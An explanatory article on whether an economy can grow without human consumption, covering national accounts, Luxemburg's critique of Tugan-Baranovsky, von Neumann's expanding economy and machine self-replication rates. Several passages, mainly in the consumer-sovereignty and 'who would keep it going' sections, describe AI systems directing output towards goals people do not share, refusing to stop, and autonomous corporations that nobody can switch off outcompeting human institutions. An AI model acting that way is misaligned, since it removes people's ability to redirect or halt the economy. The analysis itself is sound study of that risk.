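# Economic growth without human consumption: economies directed by AI systems whose goals people do not share

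## What output is for: consumption, investment and growth

Economic growth without human consumption is a hypothetical situation in which an economy's total output keeps rising but the amount of goods and services people use for themselves does not. For example, a country's measured output could double every year while its people had no more to eat, live in or enjoy. The possibility comes up in discussions of advanced artificial intelligence because AI systems and robots might one day build more of themselves with little or no human labour, and for goals that no person chose.

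Final consumption means goods and services that someone uses up to satisfy wants, such as a meal or a haircut. Investment means output that adds to the stock of things used for production, such as machines, data centres and trained AI models. Total output and human consumption have decoupled when output keeps growing but human consumption no longer grows with it.

Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, a blog essay that warns readers about its speculative futurism, starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the human race, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. Eventually, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The essay then replaces the inventor, workers and executive with algorithms and robots, and the shareholders with an algorithm-run investment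 fund. The batteries now go into trucks that haul raw materials between other companies of the same sort. If this happened everywhere, the essay argues, the economy would still show "all the signs of economic growth", with new mines, new roads and new factories full of new robots. The rules of economic statistics can confirm or refute that claim.

### How such growth would enter the statistics

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), and textbooks write it as

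GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

where C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports. Most countries compile the figure under a common international standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The current edition, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 edition.

The formula follows from a balance between supply and use, which van de Ven (2022) sets out in a course on national accounts. Everything that a country produces or imports must go somewhere: producers use it up, or someone consumes it, invests it or exports it. Subtract imports and whatever producers used up from both sides, and what remains is value added on one side and consumption, investment and net exports on the other. (The SNA puts government consumption inside final consumption and government investment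 inside investment, so G has no separate line.)

The subtraction prevents double counting. Suppose a mine sells ore for 30 to a steelmaker, who sells steel for 70 to a robot maker, who sells robots for 100. Sales add up to 200, but the three firms have added 30, 40 and 30 in value, which makes 100, the price of the robots. Ore and steel are intermediate goods and the robots are final goods. "Final" means only that no other producer used the good up during the period, so a robot put to work in a mine is a final good, just like a loaf of bread bought by a household.

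A few more terms recur in every argument about this kind of growth.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate good | Something a producer uses up within the period | The electricity a data centre burns this year |
| Depreciation | The loss in value of equipment as it wears out or ages | A robot worth 100 in January is worth 80 in December: 20 |
| Saving | Income that its owner does not spend on final consumption | A household earns 50 and consumes 40: 10 |
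| Return on capital | What an asset earns after running costs and depreciation, relative to its value | The same robot earns 30 after power and parts, less 20 of depreciation: 10, or 10 percent |
| Growth rate | The yearly change in the volume of output, with price changes removed | Output goes from 100 to 103 at constant prices: 3 percent |

If owners reinvest a share *s* of a return *r*, their capital grows at the rate *s* × *r*. With a 10 percent return, their capital grows by 5 percent if they consume half of the return and by the full 10 percent if they consume nothing. The mathematician John von Neumann modelled this second, limiting case for a whole economy.

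In the doubling country, people consume 100 a year, including public services. The country also has 20 robots, each worth 1, and each robot builds one more robot a year from sunlight and rock. Every new robot does the same, and we assume for now that none wears out.

| Year | Consumption | Investment (new robots) | GDP | Growth on the year before | Consumption as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
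| 0 | 100 | 20 | 120 | – | 83% |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 17% | 71% |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 180 | 29% | 56% |
| 5 | 100 | 640 | 740 | 76% | 14% |
| 10 | 100 | 20,480 | 20,580 | 99% | 0.5% |

By the tenth year, output is doubling annually while people live exactly as they did at the start, and the statistics are correct. The table assumes that robots could multiply like this, which is a question of engineering and economics. It shows that the accounts would balance if they did.

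Three complications affect how much growth the statistics would register. The simplest is wear. If as many robots wore out each year as the fleet built, investment would still be 20, but all of it would go to replacement and nothing would grow. GDP is called "gross" because it does not deduct this loss. Net domestic product deducts both depreciation and the depletion of natural resources. The UN Statistics Division's *Introduction* to the draft of the 2025 standard calls it conceptually superior and urges countries to publish it alongside GDP. The gap between the two measures could be very large in an economy made up mostly of short-lived machines.

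Prices matter more, and the table holds the price of a robot at 1. If the price instead halves every year as the number of robots doubles, spending on robots stays at 20, a sixth of GDP. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its recent share of spending, so a doubling in one sixth of output adds about 17 percent a year, and measured growth stays at that rate instead of climbing towards 100. Something similar already happens with AI. The blog Conversable Economist summarises a May 2026 brief by the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who put spending on AI computing power at roughly $250 billion a year and the growth of AI output, adjusted for quality, at more than 2,000 percent a year. The components in the summary, a tripling of computing capacity and a two-thirds fall in the computing needed for a given capability, multiply to about ninefold growth, so the 2,000 percent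 figure deserves some caution. Most of the increase barely shows up in GDP because the price of any given capability falls almost as fast as the quantity rises. Measured growth in a machine economy would therefore be explosive only if some buyer, human or machine, kept valuing each new robot nearly as much as the last.

With foreign trade, a single country could double its output while consumption at home stayed flat, because foreigners would consume the difference. For the world as a whole, exports and imports cancel, so any growth that does not go to consumption must go to investment. Growth without consumption is therefore puzzling when it is global, or at least when the exports do not reach foreign consumers either.

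### Why a machine cannot be a consumer

In the table, the robots' output counts as investment and nothing they use counts as consumption, because of a rule about who can consume. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Residence, institutional units and sectors*, consumption exists "to satisfy human wants or needs", and a household consists of natural persons. Households consume on their own behalf. Non-profit bodies that serve households consume on behalf of the population, as do governments when they pay for policing or public health. Corporations only produce and accumulate. The 2025 draft adds one exception, the central bank, because it supplies services to the community as a whole.

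The UN Statistics Division's *Use of income accounts* applies the rule to goods such as electricity and food. A corporation may buy the same goods as a household, but it either uses them up in production or gives them to employees as part of their pay. A free lunch for a warehouse worker is therefore the worker's consumption, while the electricity that charges a warehouse robot is a cost of running the warehouse. The robot itself is investment if it will work for more than a year. The Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* recorded 33 comments on the chapter and one substantive issue, which concerned services to non-residents. The only change to the point about corporations was in the wording of the central-bank exception.

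The rule also prevents double counting. The price of what the warehouse sells already covers its electricity, so counting that electricity as final consumption would include it twice.

A child's schooling counts as final consumption, because the standard does not treat a person's knowledge as a fixed asset. An employer's spending on staff training counts as intermediate consumption, a running cost. But software, data and databases are all on the UN Statistics Division's list of assets. A trained AI model that a firm uses for several years fits most naturally under software, so the cost of training it would count as investment.

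If a machine could have wants, which remains an open question, the statistics could not show them. Suppose an AI system controls a corporation and spends its revenue on electricity to compute things it finds interesting, without selling or keeping the results. The power company's sales rise, the corporation's value added falls by the same amount, and GDP does not change. If the system had bought more computers instead, GDP would have included them. So if machines came to direct output towards their own ends, GDP would include the output that went into building things but not the output they used up.

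The UN Statistics Division's *Production account* counts a process as production only if it has an owner, meaning a person or legal body that controls the process and takes responsibility for it. Fish on a farm are therefore output, while fish that breed unmanaged in international waters are not. Robots that multiplied on the seabed with no legal owner would seem to be treated like the wild fish, so their growth would add nothing to any country's GDP. If a shell company were registered as their owner, the same activity would count towards GDP. Growth of the kind in the table therefore requires a legal owner, although knowing who owns the robots does not by itself show who decides what they do.

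### Consumer sovereignty

The rule that only people consume reflects an older idea called consumer sovereignty, the principle that buyers' wants ultimately determine what is produced. Firms make what people will pay for, and other firms make what those firms need. People want cars and carmakers need steel, so somebody builds a blast furnace. Investment serves consumption too, because a society that invests gives up some consumption now in order to have more later. The UN Statistics Division reflects the same idea when it describes goods as "produced and ultimately consumed". Economists' standard growth models make the assumption explicit. Households in these models save for the sake of what they will consume over time, so saving for ever and never consuming would be a mistake.

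If the principle holds without exception, the doubling country cannot last, because its people will eventually want something from the robots. Slate Star Codex argues from history that the first companies had to sell to humans, because there were no other buyers. Later companies could sell to those companies, and so on, so every company exists because of some human demand. Ownership works the same way, in that funds may own funds that own firms, but people put in the first money.

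The essay also describes two ways the chain could break. In the first, one company makes mining robots from steel, another uses the robots to make steel, and the two could expand indefinitely by selling only to each other. A rich person could pay to set up such a loop but would have little reason to, so the essay predicts that one would arise only by accident. The second is drift. If a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from any household, and each layer serves the next slightly wrongly, the mine may end up serving nobody. The essay's example is a proposal for floating platforms midway between New York and London that would let financial traders exploit the delay in signals travelling at the speed of light.

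The historical argument explains where the first orders came from, but it does not show that later orders still depend on them. Once the steel and robot companies are running, they could finance their own expansion out of what they produce. A long chain of production stays tied to human wants because people can still cancel the orders, either as customers who stop buying or as shareholders who demand to have the money paid out.

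The accounts do not record whether anyone has that power. Two countries could both have exactly the figures in the table. In one, the robots belong to savers who have agreed to live modestly for ten years and then use the whole fleet to build houses and hospitals. In the other, AI systems run the fleet in order to have more robots, and would refuse to stop. The two countries' national accounts could be identical for ten years, and could still match in the eleventh if the savers decided to wait a little longer.

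The two countries differ in what would happen if people changed their minds. In a human-directed economy, however automated, resources go where people want them to go and would be redirected if people wanted something else. In a machine-directed economy, AI systems decide what most output is for, according to goals that people do not share. Neither term describes how much people consume. The savers' country is both human-directed and decoupled. Conversely, AI systems with strange goals might let human consumption rise every year because it took few resources, and the economy would still be machine-directed.

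Arguments about growth without human consumption often mix three claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that such growth is possible, meaning that production can keep expanding without more spending by people. That depends on economic theory and the physics of machines that make machines. The second is that such growth can be told apart from growth that people direct. That requires evidence, and the two countries above show why GDP figures will not provide it. The third is that a machine-directed economy is likely, which depends on how AI systems behave, who owns them, and what owners and governments do to keep control. An economist could accept that such growth is possible and still think it very unlikely, reasoning that people with the power to cancel orders rarely give it up.

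## Can an economy grow if nobody consumes?

The usual objection to growth without consumption is that somebody has to buy the output. An article on the website Resilience argues that with no labour and no consumers, capital cannot accumulate in the economy as a whole, because people without income from work will not buy Teslas or pay their mortgages.

1. Firms produce only what they expect to sell.
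2. In the end, only people buy.
3. People without wages have nothing to buy with.
4. Therefore an economy that automates all work will stall or shrink.

Firms do need buyers, with one exception. A company that builds robots and puts them to work in its own mines sells them to nobody. If one owner controlled the mines, the furnaces and the robot works, the whole chain could expand without a single sale. An economy of many separate firms does depend on sales, and the Polish economist Michał Kalecki explained where they come from. Total income consists of wages and profits. Total spending consists of what workers consume, what capitalists consume and what capitalists invest. If workers spend all their wages, those two items cancel, which leaves

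profits = capitalists' consumption + investment

An equation does not show which side determines the other. Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, argued that owners' spending determines sales for firms as a group, since capitalists can decide how much to invest and consume next year but not how much they will sell.

Suppose output is 100. Workers earn 60 and spend it, while owners earn 40, consume 10 and invest 30. Now suppose machines replace all the workers and the owners still consume 10. Output then depends on how much they invest. If they raise their investment to 90, output stays at 100. If they keep investing 30, output falls to 40, and their profit is still 40.

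Firms buy robots, so buying is not the same as consuming. The objection that only people buy in the end holds only if firms buy equipment solely to serve people later, which is a claim about firms' motives.

Some economists expect growth to slow because people will always want other people to do certain jobs. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments for and against very fast growth, responds that humans may not set all the prices. It argues that if AI systems can own property and decide what to consume, world output will also reflect their preferences, although today's national accounts would capture only what they invest.

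As for people without wages, they may still have dividends, rents, pensions or public benefits. Nor do wages have to vanish when labour's share of income does. *We Won't be Missed*, a theoretical study of an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, has growth driven by the expansion of computing while labour's share of output falls to zero. The wage itself approaches the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. If wages stayed at 50 while output rose from 100 to 10,000, labour's share would drop from a half to half of one percent without any worker taking a pay cut. (The cost of replacing a worker could of course fall below what the worker needs to live on.)

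What remains of the objection is that somebody must choose to invest, on an enormous scale, what workers used to consume.

### Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg

The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued, in Russian in 1894 and more fully in German in 1901, that an economy could grow indefinitely even if nobody consumed. The Marxist theorist Rosa Luxemburg, who quoted him at length to refute him, wrote in *The Accumulation of Capital* that his whole case rested on a table of Karl Marx's. The table divides an economy into one department that makes means of production and another that makes consumer goods, and traces how both can grow from year to year.

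Tugan-Baranovsky concluded from the table that total demand is "in a sense independent of the total volume of social consumption" and could even rise while consumption fell. If planners knew what every industry needed and could move labour and capital freely between branches, he argued, supply would never exceed demand, however little people consumed. Each year, workers would make their own means of subsistence and additional means of production, which would be used to expand production the next year. He blamed crises on disproportion between industries, such as producing more coal than furnaces can burn.

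As evidence, he also pointed out that mining and other producer industries were growing faster than consumer industries in every industrial country. Luxemburg quotes a reply by Karl Kautsky, another leading Marxist, that a peasant household once grew flax and turned it into linen with its own tools, while hundreds of firms now contribute to one shirt, including those that make the rails and steam engines that bring the cotton to port. More production therefore goes into each shirt, but its purpose is still to make the shirt. Luxemburg accepted that producer industries grew faster, but attributed this to rising productivity. She expected the gap to widen under socialism, where production would serve human needs, so the evidence fitted her view as well as his.

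Luxemburg also complained that he treated arithmetic on paper as proof of how capitalism works. In his version of the table, the wage bill shrank by 25 percent a year and accumulation continued smoothly, but in every actual capitalist country the wage bill was rising. This is a good criticism of a forecast, but it matters less for whether such growth is possible, because a consistent table is enough to show that growing output and falling consumption do not contradict each other.

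Luxemburg looked for a contradiction in her own version of the table, where spending on equipment and materials rises from five times the wage bill to six, seven and then eight times. Means of production fall short by 16 in the second year, 45 in the third and 88 in the fourth, while unsold consumer goods pile up by the same amounts. These matching shortages and surpluses are a sign of the wrong mix of goods rather than an overall lack of buyers, and shifting investment towards the machine industries would shrink both. Luxemburg objected that capitalists cannot shift it at will, because the surplus already exists as particular goods, such as bread, that cannot be turned into machines. This is a serious obstacle within a year, but a much smaller one over ten years.

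Luxemburg's more lasting objection was about purpose. In the table, the coal industry expands so that the iron industry can expand, so that the machine industry can expand, so that the consumer industries can feed the growing army of coal, iron and machine workers. She asked for whose sake this happens. Capitalists regard their workers' consumption as a cost. Their own consumption cannot be the aim of accumulation either, since they accumulate what they do not consume. They would have to be "fanatical supporters of an expansion of production for production's sake", building machines to build more machines. She called this a "merry-go-round in thin air" and thought it absurd as a description of capitalism.

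Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, defended the idea that production expands its own market. Expansion raises the income of capitalists, the income of the working class (by adding workers) and the stock of means of production. He added that the level of consumption is one of the proportions an economy has to get right, so it could not be left out. Under full automation, expansion would add no workers, so only the capitalists' income and the stock of means of production would grow.

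Even if the proportions could work, separate capitalists might never arrive at them. *SHORT note on the supermultiplier* (2020), a paper on the role of demand in growth, notes that capitalists could in principle agree to invest everything they do not consume, so that all output found a buyer. It quotes Kalecki, who wrote in 1967 that capitalists "certainly do not invest as a class", and that if they did, they might do it just as Tugan-Baranovsky prescribed. A firm that opens a mine risks that nobody else will build the furnace to use its ore. An AI system that ran the mines, furnaces and factories together would not face that risk, and neither would a group of systems that shared a goal and trusted each other's plans. Tugan-Baranovsky's planners resemble such systems more than they resemble nineteenth-century industrialists.

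### Von Neumann's expanding economy

John von Neumann formalized the idea of goods made from goods in a model he presented at Princeton in 1932 and published in German in 1938. The English version, von Neumann (1945), *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, describes an economy with any number of goods and processes for making them. In one period, process *i* uses up *a<sub>ij</sub>* units of each good *j* and yields *b<sub>ij</sub>* units. A worn machine counts as a different good from a new one, so the model can account for wear and tear.

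Von Neumann assumed constant returns to scale, so twice the inputs yield twice the outputs. He also assumed unlimited supplies of labour and natural resources. In his model, workers consume the necessities of life, which count as inputs to production, like fuel. Owners reinvest everything else.

Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the scale at which firms run process *i*, *y<sub>j</sub>* the price of good *j*, α the factor by which the whole economy grows each period, and β one plus the interest rate. An equilibrium must satisfy a condition on quantities and another on prices:

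α Σ<sub>i</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* ≤ Σ<sub>i</sub> *b<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* for every good *j*

β Σ<sub>j</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>y<sub>j</sub>* ≥ Σ<sub>j</sub> *b<sub>ij</sub>y<sub>j</sub>* for every process *i*

The condition on quantities means that the inputs for the next, larger round cannot exceed what this round produced. If some of a good is left over, its price is zero. The condition on prices means that no process can earn more than the rate of interest. If a process earns less, nobody uses it.

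Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists and that α equals β. Several patterns of production and prices may satisfy the conditions, but they all share the same growth factor, which depends only on the available technology. The equality makes sense because owners who reinvest all their income see their wealth grow at the rate of return. If the factor is below 1, the processes use up more than they make, and the economy shrinks whatever anyone does.

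### A steel firm and a robot firm

Slate Star Codex's loop, in which a steel company and a mining-robot company supply each other, is about the smallest economy that fits von Neumann's model. Suppose making a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 robots, and making a robot uses up 0.5 tonnes of steel and 0.3 robots. Neither company employs anyone, and together they start with 50 tonnes of steel and 50 robots.

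| | Steel used up | Robots used up | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel firm | 0 | 20 | 100 tonnes of steel |
| Robot firm | 50 tonnes | 30 | 100 robots |
| Both | 50 tonnes | 50 | |

The two firms have turned 50 of each good into 100 of each, so α is 2.

Technology also determines the relative price of steel and robots. Suppose a robot costs 1. With interest, output must be worth twice its inputs. A tonne of steel takes 0.2 robots to make, so it must sell for 0.4. At that price, both firms double their money. The steel firm turns robots worth 20 into steel worth 40. The robot firm starts with steel worth 20 and robots worth 30 and ends with robots worth 100.

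To double again, the steel firm needs 40 robots, and the robot firm needs 100 tonnes of steel and 60 robots. The robot firm therefore keeps 60 of its 100 robots and trades the other 40 for all the steel. The 40 robots are worth as much as the 100 tonnes of steel, so the exchange balances without any household spending.

The Resilience article claims that machines making machines at no cost would involve no money and create basically no value. Machines in this loop do have a cost, because making each robot uses up steel and robots that are together worth half a robot. Steel and robots have definite prices in terms of each other, but nothing in the loop determines what a robot is worth in bread.

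In the next case, people take some of the steel and robots produced. The next table gives steel output in tonnes and robot output in units.

| Round | Nobody consumes | People take 10% | People take 10 of each | People take half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 180 | 180 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 324 | 340 | 100 |
| 4 | 800 | 583 | 660 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1,050 | 1,300 | 100 |

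When people take a tenth of output, the growth factor drops from 2 to 1.8, and when they take half, growth stops. At a tenth, their consumption rises with output, from 10 of each good in the first round to 105 in the fifth, so the two have not decoupled. Output does decouple from consumption when people take a fixed 10 of each good every round. The growth factor then starts at 1.8 and climbs back towards 2 as their share becomes negligible.

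If people consumed slightly more, 51 of each good in every round, output would fall from 100 to 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38, at which point the loop could no longer supply them. People who own such a loop therefore gain enormously by waiting, which gives them a reason to live modestly for a while, like the savers with their robot fleet.

The loop would also fail to grow if the machines were less efficient. If making each tonne and each robot took twice the inputs, 100 of each good would yield only 100 of each, with nothing left over for people or expansion.

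These figures support Tugan-Baranovsky against the claim that unsold goods must pile up. They leave Luxemburg's question about purpose unanswered, because von Neumann's proof rests on the assumption that owners reinvest everything above necessities.

### Could demand collapse along the way?

Even if an economy could run without consumers, it might break down while it was losing them. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The workers spend everything they earn. Each owner has 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The owners want only 200 units in total, but the machines could produce 10,000, so most of the machines stand idle and nobody builds more.

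Imas turns this into a short-run model in which output depends on demand. Households spend a basic amount *B* whatever their income, plus a fraction *m* of what they earn. At first there is no investment, so firms produce only what households buy, and output *Y* is

*Y* = *B* / (1 − *m*)

Workers spend 90 percent of each extra unit of income and owners spend 20 percent. Before automation, workers receive 60 percent of income, so *m* is 0.62. With *B* at 38, output is 100. Automation then cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, which lowers *m* to 0.235. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so *B* rises only to about 40. Output drops to 52, although the economy could make far more than before. To keep output at 100, *B* would have to double, to about 76.

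Owners might invest what they do not consume, since excess saving should lower interest rates until firms borrow it and build something. Imas therefore adds investment, at 15 percent of output, and a lower limit on interest rates. After automation, investment would have to exceed half of output to keep the economy at 100, which he considers unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Output instead falls to about 37, roughly where it settles if firms keep investing 15 percent of their output. The result therefore depends on firms building machines only to serve consumers. The steel firm and the robot firm invest all of their output, and each is a profitable project for the other. Even one islander who wanted machines more than fish would create a use for the idle machines.

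Imas thinks that AI will probably not make the economy shrink, and that weak demand is more likely to slow growth than to reverse it. He expects automation to be gradual and people to keep finding new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and foreign travel. He also expects governments to act first, for instance through a public fund that gives everyone a stake in capital. He also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the problem is too little saving instead of too little spending. In that model, automation lowers wages, workers save less, and the stock of capital gradually runs down.

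Casey Barkan's *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024) describes another way for better machines to reduce output. It models an economy with a fixed stock of capital and a single firm that faces no competition for customers or workers. The old technology needs both labour and capital, and the new one needs only capital. Once the new technology becomes productive enough, the firm dismisses its workers, and its profit rises while output falls. Suppose, for illustration, that the firm makes 100 with workers and pays them 50. If machines alone can make 60, the firm prefers the machines, because it keeps all 60. If the machines keep getting more productive, output recovers and eventually passes its old level.

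The fall in Barkan's model happens because the firm gives up useful labour to save on wages, and has little to do with missing customers. The model also keeps the capital stock fixed, so machines cannot build more machines. Barkan notes that competitive models in which capital can accumulate predict unbounded growth. He writes that it is an open question how that prediction would change without competition.

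Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026) quotes a February 2026 list by the financial firm Citadel of what a lasting AI-driven slump would require. Adoption would have to speed up markedly, AI would have to replace almost all labour, computing power would have to expand without limit, governments would have to do nothing, and investment would have to make up for hardly any of the lost demand. A machine economy could meet all of these conditions except the last. It could leave people without work or public support, and output would still grow because firms would be buying from one another.

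The blog essay *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, by ralphmao, describes how an economy might pass from one state to the other. In its scenario, large firms lay off staff, small businesses go bankrupt, and new companies turn to AI infrastructure and applications. Central banks cut interest rates as unemployment rises. Credit would then be cheap just when building for machines looked more promising than building for people. The same loss of wages could therefore lead to either a slump like the one Imas describes or a boom in machine investment, depending on whether anyone wanted to borrow.

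### Who would keep it going?

People who own such a loop might keep reinvesting because they plan to enjoy the proceeds later. This works only if the robots can eventually make something the owners want. If the robots can only dig ore and make more robots, the owners are relying on selling their shares to someone else, who must rely on the same thing. When many owners want bread, the loop will have produced none, and the amount of bread a robot can buy will collapse. In a comment on the Slate Star Codex essay, a reader named Graeme argued that even if automation made nearly everyone redundant, a few million very wealthy people would remain, and they would still be consumers.

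AI systems with goals of their own could fill the gap in demand that Luxemburg saw. If they wanted films and cars, as people do, hardly anyone would doubt that they could support a growing economy, since human populations have done so. The steel firm would also have a customer if they instead wanted some large project, such as a cure for a disease, a bigger telescope or as many paperclips as possible. Some people already put their fortunes into rockets or observatories, and the economy still functions.

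An economist could reply that what counts as final use depends on the spender's intention. A billionaire who spends her own money on rockets without expecting a return does not damage anyone else's finances. But if every listed company announced that it would spend all its funds on rockets with no prospect of profit, banks and bondholders would revalue everything they held, and a financial crash would follow. An AI system that manages a firm for human owners is like those companies, because the owners bear its losses. On this view, AI systems add a new source of demand only if they spend independently of the people who own the money.

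The reply is right about the crash, but financial losses would stop the machines only if the people who lost money still had some control over them. A crash destroys claims on factories and leaves the factories standing. If the people who held the claims could take over the plant, they would sell it or put it to other uses, and the loop would end. If they could not, the loop would continue even with worthless shares, because the steel firm needs robots, the robot firm needs steel, and they can trade with each other whatever their share prices.

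People could also set up such a spender on purpose. A Slate Star Codex essay describes a philanthropist who creates an automated charity with a fixed preference for funding mathematics research. The charity would buy computers and electricity as long as it had money, whether or not anyone cared about the theorems. The essay predicts that such entities will matter only in proportion to the money they hold, and that people will keep most of the money.

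However, such an economy could arise without anyone choosing it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research aimed at preventing human extinction, describes a world in which autonomous corporations have outcompeted every human institution and carry out most trade and consumption. If these corporations could sustain and expand an economy without people, people would have nothing to bargain with, and no single person or institution would be responsible for creating that economy. Each corporation might just follow a rule to reinvest whatever it earned. Luxemburg assumed that only a fanatic would build machines forever in order to build more machines, but a program that nobody can switch off would need no enthusiasm to do the same.

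Tugan-Baranovsky's economy is therefore arithmetically possible, even without human customers. To last, it needs an investor who values expansion for its own sake or for some end other than human consumption, or a standing rule that has the same effect. Few human owners value expansion in this way for long, so the demand objection still applies wherever people can decide to stop reinvesting and start spending.

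## How fast could machines that build machines multiply?

The steel firm and the robot firm doubled their output every round, but the length of a round depends on engineering. It can be very short for software, because once a developer has trained an AI model, starting another copy takes minutes and needs only the computing power to run it. The growth theory review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised September 2025) estimates how many copies existing chips could support. If AI software could match a human brain with about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years.

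Running more copies than that would take more chips. Chip factories take years to build, and both the factories and the chips need electricity. Robots need all of this as well as metal and motors. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar (2025), argues that physical production will therefore grow more slowly than AI software. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and AI chips deliver twice the computing per dollar about every two years, while robot technology may take one to four years to double in efficiency. Robots also take longer to make more robots than AI takes to make better AI. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, according to the paper.

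Suppose a working robot needs a body, a chip and electricity, and that the number of bodies doubles every six months, the number of chips every year and the supply of electricity every two years. After four years there are 256 times as many bodies, 16 times as many chips and 4 times as much electricity, so only 4 times as many robots can work, because the slowest-growing input limits the total. The builders would then move steel and machines from robot factories to power plants, since extra bodies are useless without electricity, until all three inputs grew at the same rate. The fastest rate they could share is von Neumann's maximum growth rate. Moving resources does not help with an input that cannot grow at all, such as land.

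### Growth with self-reproducing capital

In today's economy, adding machines soon does little good because there aren't enough people to operate them. A second excavator does little for a firm with one driver. Growth in rich countries has therefore depended on technology that makes workers more productive, by about 2 percent a year according to Trammell and Korinek. If machines could do every job, including the driver's, adding machines would be enough to raise output.

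Call a balanced set of robots, chips and power plants a "machine". Suppose that each machine can build *A* machines a year, that owners reinvest a share *s* of what the machines make, and that a share *d* of the machines wears out each year. Then

growth rate = *s* × *A* − *d*

If 100 machines can each build half a machine a year, they produce the equivalent of 50 machines in a year. The owners use 10 of these for other purposes and reinvest 40, so *s* is 0.8. Ten machines wear out, so the year ends with 130. At that growth rate of 30 percent a year, the stock doubles in about 2.6 years.

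| Share reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 2.1 years |
| 80% | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 15% | 5 years |
| 20% | 0% | never |

This growth can continue without new inventions. As the machines' output multiplies, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, as in Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed*.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing without more of it. Energy production and logistics may be examples. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. As computing power expands, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, and output then grows as fast as computing power.

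Labour's share of income could still take a while to disappear. In Restrepo's model, it cannot exceed human brains' share of the combined computing power of brains and computers. He puts the capacity of today's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup> calculations per second and that of a brain at 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. Even at the low estimate, eight billion brains therefore have thousands of times the capacity of all computers. Computers' capacity would have to double about 20 times at the low estimate, or 30 at the high one, to bring the ceiling on labour's share down to 1 percent. At one doubling every ten months, that would take roughly 16 to 25 years.

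So far, *A* has stayed constant. If better designs raise it, growth accelerates because each machine multiplies faster. Suppose *A* starts at 0.5 and rises by 10 percent a year, with saving and wear as before. Growth is 30 percent in the first year, 54 percent in the sixth and 94 percent in the eleventh. After ten years the original 100 machines have become about 6,900, compared with about 1,400 if *A* had not changed. Davidson and Hadshar expect something similar for robots, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *The Industrial Explosion*. They think the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

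Owners getting richer this quickly might consume more and reinvest less. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about preferences, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. Saving could fall that fast only if people rapidly became less willing to trade consumption now for more later as they grew richer.

### A factor that cannot grow

Robots cannot make more land, and economists call such an input a fixed factor. Trammell and Korinek add one to their model and assume that it always receives the same share of income. Doubling the machines then less than doubles output, because there is less land for each machine. If capital's share of income is α, one percent more machines raises output by α percent. Write *g<sub>A</sub>* for the growth of productivity, *g<sub>K</sub>* for that of the stock of machines and *g<sub>Y</sub>* for that of output:

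*g<sub>Y</sub>* = *g<sub>A</sub>* + α*g<sub>K</sub>*

In the long run the stock of machines grows as fast as output, so the two growth rates are equal and

*g<sub>Y</sub>* = *g<sub>A</sub>* / (1 − α)

In today's economy, labour is the main factor that machines cannot multiply, and α is about 33 percent. With productivity growing at 1 percent a year, output grows at 1.5 percent. If machines take over all the work and land receives 5 percent of income, α rises to 95 percent, and the same productivity growth makes output grow at 20 percent a year. A 1 percent improvement in productivity yields 1 percent more output and therefore 1 percent more machines. These machines add another 0.95 percent to output, which allows 0.95 percent more machines, and so on. The additions to output sum to 20 percent. With α at 33 percent, they shrink much faster and sum to 1.5 percent.

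Because land is fixed, growth does not accelerate as it did in the previous example, and it eventually stops if productivity stops improving. Long-run growth also depends heavily on land's share. It would be 10 percent a year if that share were 10 percent instead of 5, and 5 percent a year if the share were 20 percent.

Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources currently account for less than 5 percent of income and that this share is not noticeably rising. It could rise a great deal if machines are a poor substitute for resources. In the extreme case, the share approaches 100 percent, and output can grow only as fast as technology increases what can be produced from a given amount of resources.

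Energy gives an idea of when that might happen on Earth. Trammell and Korinek write that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Energy use would catch up with sunlight after a little over 12 doublings. If the economy doubled every year and its energy use rose in step, that would happen within about 13 years. At 30 percent growth it would take a little over 30 years.

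### Machines that do research

If AI systems could also do research, productivity might rise faster. The size of this effect is less certain than that of automating production, because ideas tend to become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that, in the long run, research effort must grow by about 3 percent to raise technology by 1 percent, which is a research return of one third.

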